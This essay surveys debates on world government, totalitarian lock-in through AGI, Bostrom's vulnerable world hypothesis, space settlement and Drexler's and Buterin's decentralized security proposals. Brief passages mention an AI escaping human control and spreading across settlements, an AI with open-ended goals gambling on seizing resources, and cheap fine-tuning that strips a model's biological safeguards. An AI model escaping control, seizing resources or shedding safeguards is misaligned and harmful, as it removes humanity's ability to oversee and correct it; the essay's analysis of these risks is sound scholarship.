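A world government could arise through conquest instead of agreement. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. That seems too high, because a country that started at 15 per cent and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76 per cent. This might still be enough for conquest, particularly if the country could block nuclear missiles. A government that began that way would have little reason to share power.

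### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Bryan Caplan wrote "The Totalitarian Threat" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Most of the other contributors were natural scientists writing about dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. Caplan wrote about a stable totalitarian world government, which would try to control every part of its subjects' lives.

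Caplan wrote in a preview on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to open the economy.

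Other countries mattered in all these cases. They defeated Germany by force, and they affected the Soviet Union and China more slowly by being visibly richer and freer, which gave a new leader who doubted the system something better to copy. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemies or examples. Caplan adds, in a passage that Assadi quotes from the chapter, that such a state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" much more easily than they can work out which changes would endanger the regime. The state's subjects would also have nowhere to go. A Cato Institute essay makes the same objection on behalf of people who favour open borders and dislike nationalism.

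North Korea complicates this history. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions and despite the example of a far richer South Korea next door. So foreign examples do not reliably bring down a totalitarian regime, and new leaders do not always relax it. But this hardly makes a world state look safer, because a determined regime can last for generations even under outside pressures that a world state would not face.

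In a passage he reposted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave an "unconditional probability" of 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. The chapter also gives conditional estimates of 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He concluded that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one.

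80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. All these figures are guesses, since nobody has observed a world state. If a totalitarian government had a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year, roughly in line with the Soviet record, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about two in a billion. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07 per cent. Caplan's estimate is reasonable only if a world state would be many times more durable than any regime so far.

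### What could make a regime permanent

According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have usually fallen through war, resistance or failed succession plans. A state with no foreign rivals would face no threat of foreign war, but its ruler could still die, the next ruler could have different ideas, and the army could refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI might remove those weaknesses too. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can.

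A founder who writes down his wishes has to rely on later people to read them, agree with them and carry them out. An AGI could hold a much more detailed record of what he wanted. As Assadi explains, error correction would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents. AGIs would not grow old and hand over to successors with other views, and if one drifted from its goals, the others could restore an earlier version. Machines could also do the work of soldiers and officials, as Drexler had feared, which would leave nobody to refuse an order. Assadi adds that if medicine could prevent ageing, a human ruler could stay in office.

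The founders would first have to give the machines the intended goals. If they failed, the machines might still rule forever, but not on anyone's behalf. Even if they succeeded, goals that seem clear in one century may not settle a question that arises thousands of years later. An older copy of the system could say what the founders would have thought before the question came up, but that might not answer it. Hanson has also argued that large systems rot and a world government without competitors might decay. Decay would matter less for a government with no rival to take advantage of it.

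Assadi uses this mechanism to explain how humanity might escape competition and choose its own future. The same mechanism would make the tyranny Caplan worries about permanent, because a system that can stop values from drifting under competitive pressure can also stop them from improving.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) widens the question beyond tyranny. It describes space settlement as one route to lock-in, and settlement could make a plural order permanent as well as a unified one. If Hanson is right that an occupied star system is easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep it indefinitely. The universe could then contain thousands of independent societies, some of them tyrannies that no neighbour would have the resources to overthrow.

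### Unstoppable competition and an irremovable ruler

The competitive dangers would develop at very different speeds. The military race that Gubrud feared could be over in days. Digital minds might evolve over years or decades, depending on how fast people copied and edited them. Hanson's race for the stars becomes unstoppable only after growth near Earth has slowed and the colonists have a long lead. An authority needed early would therefore have to control weapons, and perhaps the copying of minds. The decision about a common authority for space could be left to later generations, who would know much more about whether they needed one.

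The risk of tyranny, by contrast, begins as soon as someone sets up an authority that nobody can resist. This favours delay, because a world that puts off founding a government can usually found one later, while a world that founds a bad one may be unable to undo it if the mechanisms of lock-in work. Caplan's conditional estimates reflect the same asymmetry, since he thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times more likely in a world with one country than in a world that keeps all the countries it has.

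Independent powers that refuse to found a world authority could still end up with one if a single power wins the race between them, and it might be less accountable than anything they would have agreed to in advance. This is the strongest part of Bostrom's case for an early singleton. But he concedes that trying to create one by force would be dangerous in a world with several strong powers, and the negotiations of 1946 showed how hard it is to create even a narrow authority by consent.

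The losses are hard to compare. The competitive futures range from a world much like the present one, which competition also shaped, to an economy with no conscious beings in it. A singleton could be anything from an unobtrusive body that keeps the peace to a regime that tortures people forever. People who think the worst competitive outcomes are unlikely, either because pleasure and curiosity are useful or because settled societies can defend themselves, have little reason to accept a permanent ruler to prevent them. Gubrud's arms race is a harder case for them, because it could kill everyone before any of the slower processes had much effect.

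An authority confined to weapons looks like the least dangerous response to that race. Assadi suggests that coordination between independent powers may be a more promising aim than world government. The weapons authority's members would have to keep enough separate strength to stop it from expanding its powers, but not enough to fight one another. Gubrud did not explain how to achieve that balance.

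## Dangerous technology and separate settlements, 2018 to 2026

Gubrud's arms race and Hanson's race for the stars are specific forecasts, so anyone who finds them far-fetched can ignore them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom tried to do without a forecast. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

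### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's people. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

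The bomb made from glass and a battery is one kind of black ball, a weapon that is too easy to use. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage the weapon can do. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to destroy part of a city, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could kill billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, or over 8,000 people today. As the number of people able to act alone grows, the chance that at least one will act approaches certainty.

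The danger comes from governments in a case he calls "safe first strike". If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear alone could have started a war. Gubrud's arms race fits this description.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, billions of people each do a little harm for a small gain, though none of them could destroy the world alone. Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half the world's population to do such harm.

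A technology could also carry a danger that nobody has noticed. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb had a yield of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. Physicists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right. A world government would offer little protection against such an error, since even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with something they believed to be safe. It could make matters worse by introducing the technology everywhere at once.

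### Policing everyone and governing every state

Before turning to drastic remedies, Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the weapons they have to stop. He calls this differential technological development and prefers it to ending invention altogether, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. The policy gains time, but it does not solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence once both are fully developed.

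Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how powerful such a weapon would be. One attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of almost four factors of ten, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is equivalent to less than a third of one factor of ten, so it would prevent devastation only in the roughly 8 per cent of cases where the original number would have been enough to cause it and half that number would not.

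That leaves two capacities the world lacks. States would need to be able to stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and some global institution would need to be able to make states cooperate even against their vital interests. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilize the world against most black balls, though some would require only one. Perfect policing at home would not stop governments from attacking each other. It might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively.

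The world also could not rely on each country to police itself. If a single attack could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The names are deliberately Orwellian. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent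 of global output, and that savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

Bostrom thinks falling costs could bring the price down to $140, but he does not work out what the system would cost to build. A worldwide system would need either the consent of every government or the means to overrule those that refuse, and this would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom expects consent at home to come easily after a disaster. He thinks that if a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

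Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for such a warning. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was a danger, and abolishing nuclear weapons might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but hopes technical safeguards could require several independent parties to approve its use.

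Bostrom claims only to have found one reason in favour of such powers, which other reasons may outweigh. That reason does not depend on legitimacy, and he acknowledges that a single superpower would be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

### Michael Nielsen on degrees of vulnerability

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously, but he treats Bostrom's hypothesis as one end of a continuum rather than as simply true or false. At the other end, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) places a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which civilization is extremely unlikely to destroy itself even in the semi-anarchic condition. How dangerous a technology is depends on what surrounds it, so the danger can change after the technology is invented. Fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters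 and building laws, and a new germ is much less of a threat to people whose immune systems can already deal with it.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds that the world moves along this continuum over time. The great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks biotechnology now lets much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction. But he points out that societies have learned to manage fire without making matches safe. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, including better materials, compliance with fire codes, and systems to detect and respond to fires.

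These points weaken Bostrom's argument less than they may seem to, because he too treats anarchy as a matter of degree and describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. Nielsen does change the choice of remedies. If dozens of unglamorous measures each make the world somewhat safer, it may not need one enormous measure. The comparison with fire supports this for dangers that strike one building or one city at a time, since societies learned fire safety from many fires, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that happens only once.

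Societies mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they appear, as they did with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol. This has worked for thousands of inventions, and in *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen expects it to keep working in the short term. He is less hopeful about a world with artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every task, because it might uncover new dangers faster than institutions could adapt.

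He thinks training each AI system to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because other developers can build systems that don't refuse. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that further training costing a few hundred dollars could undermine the biological safeguards of a freely available language model. Bostrom's problem of numbers applies to developers as well as attackers, because the caution of most developers matters less as more people become able to release a powerful model.

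Nielsen accepts that a safer world will need some surveillance, which has been important in fire, aviation and nuclear safety. He objects to making everyone's safety depend on a trusted authority, which he calls "a single point of failure, and a recipe for authoritarianism". He wants the design of the system to limit the watchers, for instance through inspections that reveal only what the inspectors need to check, but admits that nobody yet knows how to do this in general. Better technology might not be enough. Nielsen observed in 2023 that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, so somebody would still have to run the system, repair it and decide what counts as a catastrophic risk.

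A central watcher might also create some of the attackers it was built to find. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity as a whole. More surveillance could then produce more people who want mass destruction, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even doubling the number of would-be attackers would raise the risk only modestly. The same arithmetic counts against Ćirković's hope that deradicalizing such people would make the world much safer.

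Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can see roughly where the catastrophic ones, the urn's black balls, lie and avoid developing them. He has a point that the urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is, since engineers can trace the steps by which technologies develop. But a map of catastrophic technologies would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some of the people who founded today's leading AI companies.

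### Spreading out to survive

If nobody can make a technology safe, some people might still move out of its reach. Ćirković considers large-scale settlement of space the strongest protection against almost every global catastrophe, partly because people could test risky technologies far from everyone else. He concedes that such settlement is not a near-term prospect.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that spreading to other planets would help protect humanity but would be far from sufficient. If each settlement's risk of failing were independent of the others, every new settlement would make it less likely that all of them would fail together, and with enough of them humanity could survive indefinitely. But disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values can all pass from one planet to another. Ord expects that an AI that had escaped human control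 would reach every settlement if it reached one. A vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would expand at close to the speed of light, would also reach them all.

Asteroids are the clearest example of a risk that settlements would remove. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an impact causing human extinction is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, the chance over the next thousand years is about one in 100,000, so asteroids are a good reason to leave Earth eventually but not to hurry.

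The larger risks come from people. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that humanity is in a brief dangerous period after which it will be much safer, and he does not think that settling Mars would make it so. A group able to design a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could presumably get it to Mars too. This argument is persuasive for a deliberate attack but less so for an accident. If a germ escaped from a laboratory, nobody would be trying to carry it to Mars, and the settlers might have time to turn ships away.

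### Whether the settlements would fight

Settlements might also create dangers that a single planet does not have. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Phil Torres (2018), a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued that settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their bodies and minds until they became separate species. These species would have their own religions and politics, little basis for understanding one another, and reason to fear the rest. Torres concluded that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely.

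The argument borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a government live in constant fear of attack and need a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. In the Nautilus article, Torres sees little hope of such a ruler on a cosmic scale, because a state can keep order only if its branches work together. Even a call for help would take years to travel between stars. In a longer paper the same year, Torres recommended delaying settlement for as long as possible.

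The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries about wars within the solar system. He compares a settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia, but "with hydrogen bombs". He warns that beams from future weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, though he concedes that the outer solar system is too large for an attack to arrive so soon.

In his reply to Torres, Ćirković distinguishes between scales of distance he thinks Torres confused. A radio message takes minutes or hours within the solar system, years or decades between neighbouring stars, and thousands of years or more across the galaxy. Ancient empires coped with delays of years, so he thinks only the longest distances would have the effects Torres fears.

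Ćirković also expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in any war between stars, because an invader would have to bring or find all its supplies. An invader looking for resources could take any of billions of undefended stars, and defenders facing defeat could destroy most of what the invader had come for. Torres had also mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy.

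This is a good answer to the fear of interstellar fleets, but it does not address Deudney's concern about the inner solar system, where people would settle first. It also leaves out attacks that need no fleet. Ćirković expects fanatics to spread their beliefs by radio signals and self-copying software, because this would be much easier than an invasion and could reach every settlement that was listening. He hopes that defences against such attacks will improve, and that beings who have left biology behind will also lose the aggression that natural selection gave them. Hanson's work on competition is a reason to doubt the second hope, because selection could also act on digital minds if some copied themselves faster by taking what others had.

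Ćirković is more persuasive about diversity. He argues that people on Earth will also grow more different as they gain the power to redesign themselves, and that they will be much easier to attack than settlers around another star. So anyone who opposes settlement because diversity leads to war has the same reason to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. He finds this conclusion repugnant and says the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. He adds in a note that much of the objection may apply to Bostrom's singleton. But the atrocities he lists do not show that diversity is harmless, because people usually try to impose uniformity on groups that differ from their own.

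Matthew Rendall doubts that distant societies would have much to fight about. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they have little to do with each other. Barriers such as the Amazon may help explain why South American states have fought so few wars. In response to Ord, he points out that dangerous information needs a receiver as well as a sender. Some groups would settle new planets to get away from Earth's civilization, or specifically to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

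Rendall admits that the isolation would be imperfect, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. A hostile AI could also send a probe, even if nobody listened to its broadcasts. Rendall replies that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, who might also have time to see the probe coming. But an AI that wanted as much raw material as possible would have an ordinary motive to attack them. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so his argument is much stronger for settlements around other stars than for those on other planets.

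A settlement that survived by refusing contact would also have to stop its own members from contacting other worlds, and perhaps from leaving. Nozick valued having many communities because people could choose among them, a freedom that sealed settlements would give up for safety. Rendall accepts that the overall result could be bad if most settlements became dystopias.

Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls space settlement humanity's best bet for long-term survival but argues that work on governing it has to start now. He says space governance has made almost no progress in recent decades. If he is right, independent settlements would need some common framework before most of them existed.

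### An illustration with ten societies

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on whether disasters spread. Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate of any real risk, that ten independent societies each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster.

If a disaster in any one of the ten societies would kill everyone, humanity survives a century only if all ten avoid disaster every year. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent per society, the chance of that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A single society with the same yearly risk would have a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

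Suppose a world authority could reduce the whole world's risk to that of the single society, but might turn out to be permanently terrible. If a terrible future is exactly as bad as extinction, the authority loses its advantage only when the chance of such a future exceeds about 59 per cent, because the remaining 41 per cent of 90 is about 37. The threshold is lower if some futures are worse than extinction. If permanent tyranny is as much worse than extinction as a good future is better, the threshold is about 30 per cent. Caplan's guess of 25 per cent for lasting totalitarianism in a world with one country is below both thresholds.

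This calculation favours the ten societies by assuming that none of them ever becomes a permanent tyranny, but its assumption that unification removes nine-tenths of the danger favours the authority much more. Putting ten laboratories under one government does not reduce their number. The authority makes the world safer only to the extent that it prevents accidents and attacks, and ten separate governments could do some of that themselves.

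The result reverses if every disaster stays where it starts. Each society then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of failing during the century, and the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in 100 billion. Humanity as a whole would almost certainly survive, but people would still not be safe, since there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one society would fail.

This changes if there is also a 0.01 per cent chance per year of something that would destroy all ten societies at once, such as an uncontrolled AI. The chance of extinction over the century rises to about 1 per cent, more than 100 million times what it was. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared danger, which founding ten more societies would not reduce. Three societies would be nearly as safe as ten, because the chance that all three would fail separately is already below 0.1 per cent.

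Real disasters would probably spread only some of the time. If one in ten reaches everybody, the ten societies together produce fatal disasters at the same rate as the single society, and their chance of surviving the century is again about 90 per cent. In this simple model, dividing the world into *n* societies improves the odds of survival only if fewer than about one disaster in *n* spreads to all of them. A hundred societies would have to contain 99 of every 100 disasters to match the odds of a single society.

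Whether more independence means more safety therefore depends on how often a disaster in one society spreads to the others, and on whether each additional society is another source of disasters. The answer will vary with the technology. A famine caused by bad government mostly stays within the country that caused it, so having many countries offers protection. A pandemic or an AI that copies itself across the internet may spread across borders, in which case more societies help only if each can keep its own people and machines under control. Settlements around different stars could contain far more kinds of disaster than countries that share an atmosphere and a communications network. But nobody is likely to live in them for a very long time, and the dangers that worry Bostrom and Nielsen could arrive much sooner. Until then, independent societies will need defences and agreements to stop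 disasters from spreading.

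## Proposals for security without a single authority, 2018 to 2026

Drexler's 1986 plan left one leading force in charge of the world's security until its active shields were ready. In his later work, no single force has that role, and the great powers stay independent and suspicious of one another. He looks for reasons why each should still prefer a settlement to a contest for dominance. He presented the idea in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and has developed it since 2024 in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

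Drexler assumes that AI will let people design and build complex systems quickly and on a huge scale. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, calls this condition hypercapability. He expects the resulting wealth to make sharing more attractive than fighting. Defensive forces would make each side less afraid, and inspections would confirm that those forces were defensive.

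### Why sharing might beat fighting

When resources are fixed, one power can gain only what another loses. Moderate growth barely changes this. Suppose two powers start with half each, the total grows by 50 per cent, and one of them takes 90 per cent of the new total. The other is left with less than a third of what it had. But if the total grows a thousandfold, the power left with 10 per cent has 200 times what it started with. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everybody gains greatly "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

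People also tend to value extra resources less when they already have a lot. Drexler's 2024 article of the same title as the talk models this with a logarithm, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Under this model, taking everything is only slightly better than taking a fair share when both are compared with what people have today, and the attempt might start a war that destroys everything.

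Drexler does not calculate the odds at which a power would gamble. As an illustration, suppose two powers have one unit of resources each, and AI will increase the total to two million. They can divide it equally, or one can try to take it all. If the attempt fails, that power is left with the one unit it has today.

Let value be the base-10 logarithm of resources. Today's unit is worth 0, half the new total is worth 6, and all of it is worth about 6.3. A gamble that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 6.3*p* on average, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above about 95 per cent. If value is instead proportional to resources, winning everything is twice as good as sharing, and the threshold is about 50 per cent. The same method gives these thresholds for smaller amounts of growth:

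| Growth in total resources | Chance of success needed if value rises with the logarithm | Chance needed if value is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 37% | 25% |
| Thousandfold | 91% | 50% |
| Millionfold | 95% | 50% |

Logarithmic value fits people who want resources mainly for their own comfort, and governments that answer to them. Most voters in Norway or Japan would presumably take a guaranteed fortune over a bet on owning the world. Proportional value fits anyone who can always use more resources to further their goal, such as a missionary religion that measures success in converts or a philanthropist who wants as many happy lives as possible. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, expressed a view close to this in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He accepted in principle a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth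 and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. An AI with an open-ended goal might reason the same way.

Even so, two rivals who valued resources proportionally could both expect to gain by fighting only if they overestimated their odds, because their actual chances of victory add up to at most 100 per cent.

A wish for relative status weakens the argument more. Suppose a government cares equally about its wealth, on the logarithmic scale, and its share of the world's resources, and scores each from 0 for defeat to 1 for total victory. An equal division scores 0.95 for wealth but only 0.5 for share. The average is about 0.73, so the government should gamble if its chance of winning is above 73 per cent. If it wants supremacy and regards an equal share as no better than defeat, the division scores 0 for share and the threshold falls to about 48 per cent, and no amount of growth would raise it above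 50.

Great powers have at least some of this motive. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 aimed at global technological dominance, and China's claim to Taiwan is not mainly about the island's resources. Drexler thinks abundance would soften some rivalries, since billionaires with starships would still be ahead even if the poorest people had orbital spacecraft. But he accepts that a desire for power over others "remains problematic", and he adds in a later note that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

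The argument also requires leaders to consider the whole expansion at once. Drexler himself says that a series of small decisions differs from one decision about an enormous change. If growth comes in steps of 50 per cent and a government looks only at the next step, it needs just a 37 per cent chance of success each time.

The half also has to be guaranteed. If an agreement has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and a power whose partner breaks it ends up where it is today, the threshold falls from 95 to 76 per cent. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model in which bargaining fails mainly because the sides misjudge each other's strength or cannot commit to keeping a bargain. The paper applies the model to conflict between people and AI, but rival states have both problems too, and greater wealth does not solve them. A state that grew faster than its partner could later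 reopen the division.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could make its superiority permanent by claiming unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system, where there is perhaps a billion times as much energy as on Earth. It might not need to fight for them. Nobody would lose anything they already had, which makes it harder to say when others should resist.

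### Forces that can only defend

A power that does not want to dominate may still arm itself because it fears that others want to. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) illustrates the choice between defence and dominance with a points example. If both sides settle for defence, each gets 95 points. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, the result for either could be anything from a great victory to a catastrophe.

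Drexler argues that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose the shared 95. Under his own numbers, though, they have no reason for that confidence. If a rival has settled for defence, seeking dominance earns 100 instead of 95. If the rival seeks dominance, doing the same replaces a certain loss with an uncertain contest. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

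Inspection could change the choice even if the inspectors were not very good. Suppose that a state caught cheating returns to an arms race worth zero points on average. If inspectors have more than a 5 per cent chance of detecting the cheating early enough for the other side to respond, cheating is worth less than 95 points.

They would also need to know what to look for. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states have least to fear from one another when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could create both conditions.

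He takes an unusual view of the second. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) objects to the idea of technologies that favour defence because it assumes that countries deploy attackers and defenders in roughly equal numbers. Even if it takes ten interceptors to stop one missile, which makes attack look cheaper, a country with 10,000 interceptors is safe from a neighbour with 100 missiles. Rivals with enormous industrial capacity could agree to build defences on that scale and keep their offensive forces small.

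This is better than waiting for a technology that makes defence easy. But the factories that produced 10,000 interceptors could presumably produce missiles instead, and Gubrud's warning about build-ups that take a day applies to them. The agreement protects people only as long as inspectors can detect such a switch in time.

Superior numbers also do little against some weapons. Drexler accepts that an engineered pandemic might be impossible to stop once it had started, and suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the germ. He calls it a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Positioning it is the hard part, because somebody has to put the monitors in every laboratory in the world, including those of governments that do not want them. Drexler acknowledges that this "immediately suggests dystopian prospects".

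### Inspections that keep secrets

His response is structured transparency, meaning technical and legal arrangements that reveal only the information needed for an agreed purpose. *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes systems that can remove names from data, limit how many questions an investigator may ask, refuse certain kinds of question, or seal old records. They can also require several key-holders to approve a sensitive search, and overseers can withdraw permissions after an abuse.

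In a search for people planning a biological attack, AI systems inside a sealed computing environment would read large amounts of private data but could report only specific signs of a threat. A human investigator could then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and would need substantial evidence to ask more, much as a prosecutor needs grounds for a subpoena. Bostrom's freedom officers, by contrast, would receive recordings directly. But the sealed system still collects everything, so its safety depends on the rules about what leaves it, and a government that controlled the machines might rewrite those rules.

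The idea is more persuasive between states, because each is independent of the other and has a strong interest in catching its abuses. Drexler's examples are agreements between Washington and Moscow. Each side let the other fly surveillance aircraft over its territory, with limits on the number of flights and the quality of the cameras. Each also allowed inspectors into its missile sites on agreed terms and exposed the contents of its silos to satellites. Neither side had to trust the other or reveal how its weapons worked.

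AI could extend this to information that is now too sensitive to show anyone. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that AI systems that are secure enough could act as trusted intermediaries. For example, two governments might let such a system read both arms budgets and report only whether either government had broken a limit.

Drexler names complexity, reliability and trust as the main obstacles, and expects all three to grow with the size of the system. Structured transparency can make an agreement easier to check, but it cannot stop a government that has lost interest from leaving. The United States left the treaty on surveillance flights in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

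### Defences without a treaty

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defences that do not depend on agreement between great powers. In a 2023 essay he set out d/acc, in which "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though also for "decentralized", and "acc" for "acceleration". He would speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more control over them.

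Buterin's examples cover germs, cyberattacks, misinformation and ordinary weapons. Better ventilation and air filters would slow a pandemic whoever started it. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone is entitled to a service without revealing who they are. He also points to Switzerland, where mountains have made conquest difficult and helped a decentralized political system survive.

Bostrom had already recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin adds that protective technologies should be judged by who controls them. A town can install air filters without anyone's permission, and nobody can use the filters to control the town. This makes Buterin's d/acc the easiest of these proposals to start on, and much of it would be worth doing even if the larger fears turned out to be unfounded.

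It is less clear what defences a town could install against a hostile superintelligence. In a 2025 sequel, Buterin suggested that if making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes was not enough, the world should be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to favour one country. Although this power is carefully limited, it is global, and Buterin, an advocate of decentralization, seems to have concluded that somebody would need to be able to restrict computing worldwide in an emergency.

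The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986, has made the broader case for many centres of power. Peterson wrote *Gaming the Future* (2022) with Allison Duettmann and Mark S. Miller. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence, in which people and institutions with different knowledge and goals make requests of one another. Because they do so voluntarily, both sides usually gain. The chapter proposes admitting AI systems to this arrangement as new participants, and argues that there is no need to build a single machine with the right values.

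The chapter takes the United States Constitution as its model. The framers gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another instead of trying to find rulers with perfect motives. They accepted some inefficiency to reduce the risk of tyranny. The chapter applies the same reasoning to software, where each component should have only the access it needs, and to AI, where many systems would watch one another for misconduct. Its modest aim is to "preserve robust multipolarity until later intelligences can build on it".

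The analogy doesn't cover the hardest part of the dispute over world order. American institutions check one another inside a country with a single army and a supreme court, and when eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the army forced them back. Rival countries have no shared army or court to enforce their agreements. Another argument in the chapter is that each participant will support the common rules as long as it is a small player among many, which gives no protection once one of them becomes large.

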